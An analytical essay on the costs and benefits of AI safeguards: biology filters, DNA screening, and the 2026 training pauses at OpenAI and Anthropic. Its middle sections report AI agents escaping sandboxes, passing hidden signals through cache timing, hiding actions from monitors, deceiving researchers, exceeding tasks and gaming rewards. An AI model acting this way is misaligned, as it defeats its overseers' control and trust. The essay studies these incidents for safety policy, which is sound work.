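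Screening DNA orders has a clear advantage over filters, because it also covers people who use open models or no AI at all. It puts most of the burden on a small industry and its customers, and doesn't affect students who have questions about viruses. But a developer can turn on a filter right away, while screening needs a law to be effective, since an attacker could otherwise order from a company that doesn't screen.

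Filters and screening also work well together because they have different weaknesses. Screening's effect on the value of filters is less obvious and depends on the numbers.

### How much risk must the filters remove?

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical danger threshold for biology, as they had for cybercrime, but concluded that there was too little evidence. A break-even analysis needs less evidence because it starts from the filters' cost.

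The first step is to estimate what the filters cost everyone. The 1% figure for computing comes from Anthropic, and the other inputs are assumptions. The middle case assumes, for instance, that developers spend $50bn a year running closed frontier models and that 300,000 biologists each lose $4,000 worth of help.

| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, at 1% of $20bn, $50bn or $100bn | $0.2bn | $0.5bn | $1.0bn |
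| Staff, outside testing and identity checks | $0.1bn | $0.3bn | $0.5bn |
| Answers that users lose | $0.2bn | $1.2bn | $3.5bn |
| Total | $0.5bn | $2.0bn | $5.0bn |

If a life is valued at $10m, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the smallest the survey counted, would be a loss of $1tn. Righetti's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.85%), or $14tn. A middle value might be 500,000 deaths, or $5tn. These sums leave out illness and economic damage, and including them would make the filters look better.

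In the middle case, the filters must lower the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, to be worth their cost. This is the $2bn cost divided by the $5tn loss. The required reduction ranges from 0.0036 percentage points, with the lowest cost and the largest loss, to 0.5 points, with the highest cost and the smallest loss.

Whether the filters are worth their cost depends on how much risk the models add. The table shows what share of that risk the filters would have to remove.

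| Risk that unfiltered closed models add each year | High cost, small loss | Middle case | Low cost, large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 points (Righetti's estimate) | 59% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 points (the survey's answer if a trial found fivefold uplift) | Impossible | 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 points | Impossible | 80% | 7% |
| None | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Suppose the models would add 0.4 points of risk without filters, and the filters stop 70% of attackers from getting useful help. In the middle case, the filters are worth their cost unless more than about six in seven of the blocked attackers find equally good help elsewhere. If half of them find it, the filters still prevent 0.14 points of risk, which is worth $7bn a year, at a cost of $2bn.

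The original classifiers would probably not have been worth their cost. At 23.7% of $50bn, computing alone would cost nearly $12bn, and the total would be about $13bn. To justify that, the filters would have to remove two-thirds of the 0.4 points. With a 70% success rate, they could do so only if fewer than one in twenty blocked attackers switched to another model. Anthropic's engineers changed the conclusion by making the filter cheaper, while the estimates of the danger remained as uncertain as before.

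A broader filter is worthwhile only if the extra blocking justifies its extra cost. If blocking ordinary dual-use research as well would cost biologists another $3bn a year, it would have to lower the chance of an epidemic by a further 0.06 percentage points. That is a larger reduction than the narrow filter needs to justify its entire cost, and the extra topics are by definition less dangerous. Developers should therefore start with the narrow filter, and exempt verified scientists if they broaden it.

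Compulsory DNA screening could also change the answer. If screening stopped 80% of attacks whatever model the attacker had used, it would cut the filters' benefit to a fifth, from 0.14 points to 0.028. That would be worth $1.4bn, less than the filters' $2bn cost. The filters would still be worth their cost if few attackers switched to other models. Since screening also works against people who never use a closed model, a government that could have only one of the two should probably choose screening. The case for filters is stronger until the government has an effective screening law.

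Whether the filters are worth their cost depends mainly on whether the best closed models can help an attacker substantially more than any unfiltered model can. In the middle case, where filters stop 70% of attackers, that extra help must raise the annual chance of an epidemic by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,750, for the filters to be worth their cost. The trial of mid-2025 models provides no evidence of an effect that large, but it was far too small to rule one out. The developers' own judgments in 2026 make such an effect plausible for newer models. The cheap, narrow filters look worth having on the most capable closed models, mainly because they cost so little compared with the expected harm from even a small chance of a large epidemic.

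The benefit of these filters fades once anyone can download an equally capable model, so they aren't worth keeping on every model forever. At that point, the developer should test whether its newest model still gives attackers an advantage, and drop the filter from any older model that doesn't. The most useful evidence would be a new laboratory trial with current models, which might cost a few million dollars, about as much as the filters cost every day.

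## When is delaying a model worth its cost?

Narrow biology filters withhold a small share of a model's answers. Delaying the model withholds all of them, which usually makes delay the most expensive of the common safeguards. A delay is worth its cost if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B + r × L

where p₀ is the chance of a loss of size L if the developer goes ahead now, p₁ is the chance if it waits, B is the cost of waiting (mostly benefits that people get later), and r is the extra chance of the loss from rivals that move ahead in the meantime.

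Suppose releasing a new model today brings a 2% chance of the $10bn loss, and a month of safety work would lower this to 1%. The work reduces the expected loss by $100m. Waiting the extra month costs users and the developer $50m in lost benefits, and the work itself costs $10m. Some users also switch to a less careful rival, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of the loss, or $20m in expected loss. After subtracting these costs, the delay leaves society $20m better off.

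If the developer delayed the release by a month but put nobody on safety work, the chance would still be 2%, and the delay would lose $70m. The delay could still help if outsiders used the time, for instance to patch software that the model could attack.

Each extra month of delay tends to bring a smaller gain. If a second month lowered the chance only from 1% to 0.7%, it would be worth $30m and cost $80m, so the developer should release the model after the first. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing is about giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than about a fixed delay.

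Two of the terms are easy to get wrong. B depends on what else the delay holds up. If the next model still arrives on schedule, users lose one month of the new model's advantage over the old one. If every later model also arrives a month late, they lose more, because later models are probably more valuable. p₀ − p₁ should include only what the delay made possible. Engineers can often fix a sandbox while training continues elsewhere, but stopping helps if it frees people to work on the fix, or if continuing would be dangerous until the fix is finished.

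### The pauses of 2026

During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside systems without permission. Both companies held back some of their work, and Anthropic had already begun to do so in the spring.

| Decision | What the company held back | What it wanted time for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to training tasks for about a month, and most new product features | Removing flawed tasks and improving security |
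| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training for several weeks, and some cybersecurity tests | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Sealing off research systems and monitoring more of them |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models for 11 days | Finding and closing routes to the internet |
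| OpenAI, late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that keeps to its instructions |

OpenAI said the security work behind its August pause had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It moved safety research to the new, secured systems first, which suggests the pause had also delayed some of that research.

By September, OpenAI had reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These improvements are large, but they include the effects of everything OpenAI learned between the two models, so they can't show what the pause added. OpenAI also believed that the safeguards it already used on public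 products would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. If so, much of the benefit came from applying existing protections to research, which OpenAI could have done earlier without a crisis.

The evidence for the September pause is better. During the pause, which ran from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes one experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache.

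Fixing these flaws probably lowered the risk, but nobody knows by how much. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so the existing protections might have caught an escape anyway. If the pause cost $500m and a serious escape would do $100bn of damage, the fixes would have to lower the chance of such an escape by 0.5 percentage points for the pause to break even.

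Some of the benefit went to people outside OpenAI. One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that much popular web software uses, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions. The report also gives reason for caution about OpenAI's defences. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

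The pause also had a lasting downside. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. If practising on stored pages makes the models worse at using the real web, users will still be getting worse results long after the 11-day pause.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of users going without a better model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was supposed to arrive in October and to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI scrapped it, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Users waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned, and the model they got may be better than the one they missed.

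That is a modest sacrifice to avoid an agent that ignores limits on what it may do. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to avoid it, since businesses won't trust such an agent with their accounts. An analyst would most like to know how often each version oversteps its authority. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) instead relays the company's claims about better documents, stronger performance and lower cost, which bear on B rather than the risk.

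### What Anthropic's pauses bought

Starting in April, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. At $25,000 a month each, three months of their time would cost about $11m. The features they would otherwise have built were probably worth more than that, since Anthropic was willing to pay them to build those features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers the reassignment together with the summer pauses, but most of the reassignment came before the July incidents, so it can't have been a response to them.

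The April freeze applied to reinforcement learning environments, the scored practice tasks on which a model trains. A badly designed task may reward a model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. The company stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10% of the tasks then in use. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them.

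Anthropic also tested the effect of flawed tasks by training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, never misbehaved to the same degree.

This experiment comes closer to a test with and without the safeguard than anything OpenAI published about its pauses. It shows that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. But the model was trained on an extreme concentration of bad tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would turn out if a tenth of its tasks had flaws, which we would need to know to judge what the freeze was worth. The freeze also missed some problems because some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false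 alarms.

Developers can keep a delay short by catching the problem early. In February, Anthropic noticed that one of its models was piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. It discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. If it had found the problem after months of further training, it would have had to choose between a much longer delay and a flawed model.

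### Growth against the risk of extinction

None of these pauses lasted more than a few months. Longer delays could postpone large gains in income and health, and several economists and philosophers have modelled when such gains justify a risk of extinction.

Charles Jones, whose later model concerned how much to spend on safety, examined the use of AI itself in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest version, society can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off for good. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. Society chooses the number of years, T, that maximises

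e^(−δT) × u(c₀ e^(gT))

where δ is the 1% annual risk, g is the 10% growth rate, c₀ is today's consumption and u is the wellbeing people get from what they consume. The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is how well off the survivors are. Each extra year adds 10% to consumption and takes away 1% of the chance of being alive to enjoy it. It is therefore worth running AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times.

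How fast society reaches that point depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption.

| When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years of running AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 4% |

Under the first assumption, people would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Under the second, even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so people would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. Economists can't settle which assumption is right for incomes many times higher than anyone has today, and the choice between them changes the answer by decades.

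People don't tire of longer lives in the same way. Jones finds that even on the second assumption, people may accept large risks if AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes. For instance, an AI that doubled everyone's remaining years could be worth up to a 50% risk.

This version of the model can't be used to estimate what a delay for safety work is worth, because the only options are running AI and stopping it, and nothing makes AI safer. If researchers could first halve the annual risk to 0.5%, society's net gain from AI under the second assumption would nearly quadruple.

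### Counting the people who die in the meantime

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. Without a medical breakthrough, they will all eventually die, so he compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease. Delay makes the operation safer, but some patients die while they wait. He concludes that even high risks are often worth taking, and that it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

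About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths but has a 20% chance of killing everyone if developers launch it now. A year's delay is worth the deaths it allows if it lowers that chance by at least 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%. If superintelligence would prevent only half of those deaths, 0.3 points would be enough.

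So even someone who counts every life lost to delay should want to wait as long as another year would lower the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point, and no longer. The main issue is therefore how fast safety research reduces that risk, which nobody has measured. If future generations count too, much less progress would justify waiting, because a year's delay would do them little harm.

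The case for launching sooner also depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would prevent most deaths. If cures still needed years of clinical trials and factory building, launching a year earlier would save far fewer people.

### More safety work without a delay

A developer might also be able to reduce the risk without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Gan models a developer that initially gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to research that makes models more capable, and 5% to research that makes them safer. The scenario covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts, and the danger is that people permanently lose control of it.

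Gan then moves computing from customers to safety research. Capability research keeps its half of the computing, so every new capability arrives on the original date. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth. Most of the extra safety work comes early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger and because customers lose less while the models are weaker.

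| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With a 12-month pause at the start (assumed) | With safety work taken from customers (result) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 51% |
| 25% | 10% | 14% |

The pause reduces the risk more, but Gan assumed the figures for it. He took the 75% and 40% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, and chose to read the 40% as the result of a year-long pause. He then set the productivity of safety research to match. The fall to 51% therefore depends on the assumption that safety research works well. Someone who thinks a year's pause would achieve little should also expect little from moving computing power to safety research. Gan presents the results as consequences of such assumptions, not as estimates of the real risk.

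Other assumptions matter as well:

- Half of what safety researchers would normally learn requires no computing of its own, and the rest has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.
- The danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, and safety knowledge never becomes outdated.
- A regulator can see how the developer uses its computing and can enforce the split.
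- The only rival is a deadline, which forbids any capability from arriving more than 12 months late.

The model also shows why slowing down can increase risk. Each step up in capability adds some risk regardless of speed, and more builds up every month that a dangerous AI is in use. Slower progress means more months at each level, so the total risk would rise if nobody learned anything in that time. If researchers learn quickly, slowing down reduces the total risk because they know more by the time each new capability arrives.

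Slowing capability research sometimes does less harm than taking computing from customers. A slowdown postpones all the benefits of the finished system, and customers lose a lot if all the research computing could go to them once the system is finished. If that computing couldn't serve customers, they would lose much less from a delay, and the developer should cut capability research as well. Slowing research also does less harm when a developer already uses most of its computing for research. Gan puts the tipping point at a research share of 64%, and notes that at least 73% of one developer's computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts for 2026.

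Delays can also be shorter than one would expect. In the model, halving the share of computing that goes to capability research postpones the end of the period by only about four months, because the cut slows research by less than a third and the developer's total computing keeps growing. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. A regulator that wanted a full year's delay would have to cut the share much further.

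### An extra year or two

The most prominent proposal for a longer slowdown is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argues that an "extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He doesn't want to halt training. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

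Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. In the delay condition, p₀ − p₁ would have been small then. That is a good reason to delay late rather than early, and it fits Bostrom's advice to pause just before deployment. But waiting until there are more capable models to study also means working with more dangerous ones. Amodei doesn't estimate how much risk a year of alignment research would remove, so his case depends on the same unmeasured quantity as the mathematical models.

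Under his three-step plan, developers would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two need cooperation. He would also limit China's access to advanced chips so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

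Coordination matters because it changes r. Suppose two developers each face the choice in the opening example, but a rival that moves ahead adds 0.6 percentage points of risk instead of 0.2. If one developer pauses alone for a month, it prevents $100m of expected loss, but waiting costs $60m and the rival adds $60m of expected loss, for a net loss of $20m. If both pause, they prevent about $200m of expected loss at a cost of $120m, for a net gain of $80m. Users would lose somewhat more with neither new model available, but that extra loss would have to reach $40m per developer to cancel the gain. The National makes the related commercial point that common rules keep any one company from bearing the cost of restraint alone.

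Two American companies can't remove the risk from developers elsewhere. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Competition is a stronger objection to long delays than to short ones. Gan set a 12-month deadline, judging that a rival would need about a year to catch up. If that is roughly right, American companies could slow down together for several months without losing their lead, but the second of Amodei's two years would require China's agreement or much stricter controls on chips.

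In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) responds to the same problem by proposing instead to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead regardless, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. This makes sense if he is right about how long alignment will take. But a pause that ended without a deal would still have used up part of the lead, so its value depends heavily on the chance that China agrees.

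Others see no need to slow down because they doubt the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers criticised the 2023 call for a pause as a distraction from how people were already misusing AI. If catastrophe is only a hypothetical threat, a year's delay sacrifices a lot for almost no benefit. This objection is weaker against the short pauses of 2026, which were also used to fix ordinary security flaws and hold back an agent that exceeded its instructions.

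In November, Amodei (2026) again called a full pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself. Anthropic also voluntarily adopted a small version of this limit. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

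Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this offer hopelessly inadequate. He is right if the aim is delay, because even over the six further generations of models that he assumes, the waits would add up to 84 days, and Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model throughout. But 14 days may be enough for testers to find that a new model cheats or deceives before it starts this work. The value of the wait therefore depends on how many people examine the model in those two weeks, and on whether Anthropic would extend the wait if they found a problem.
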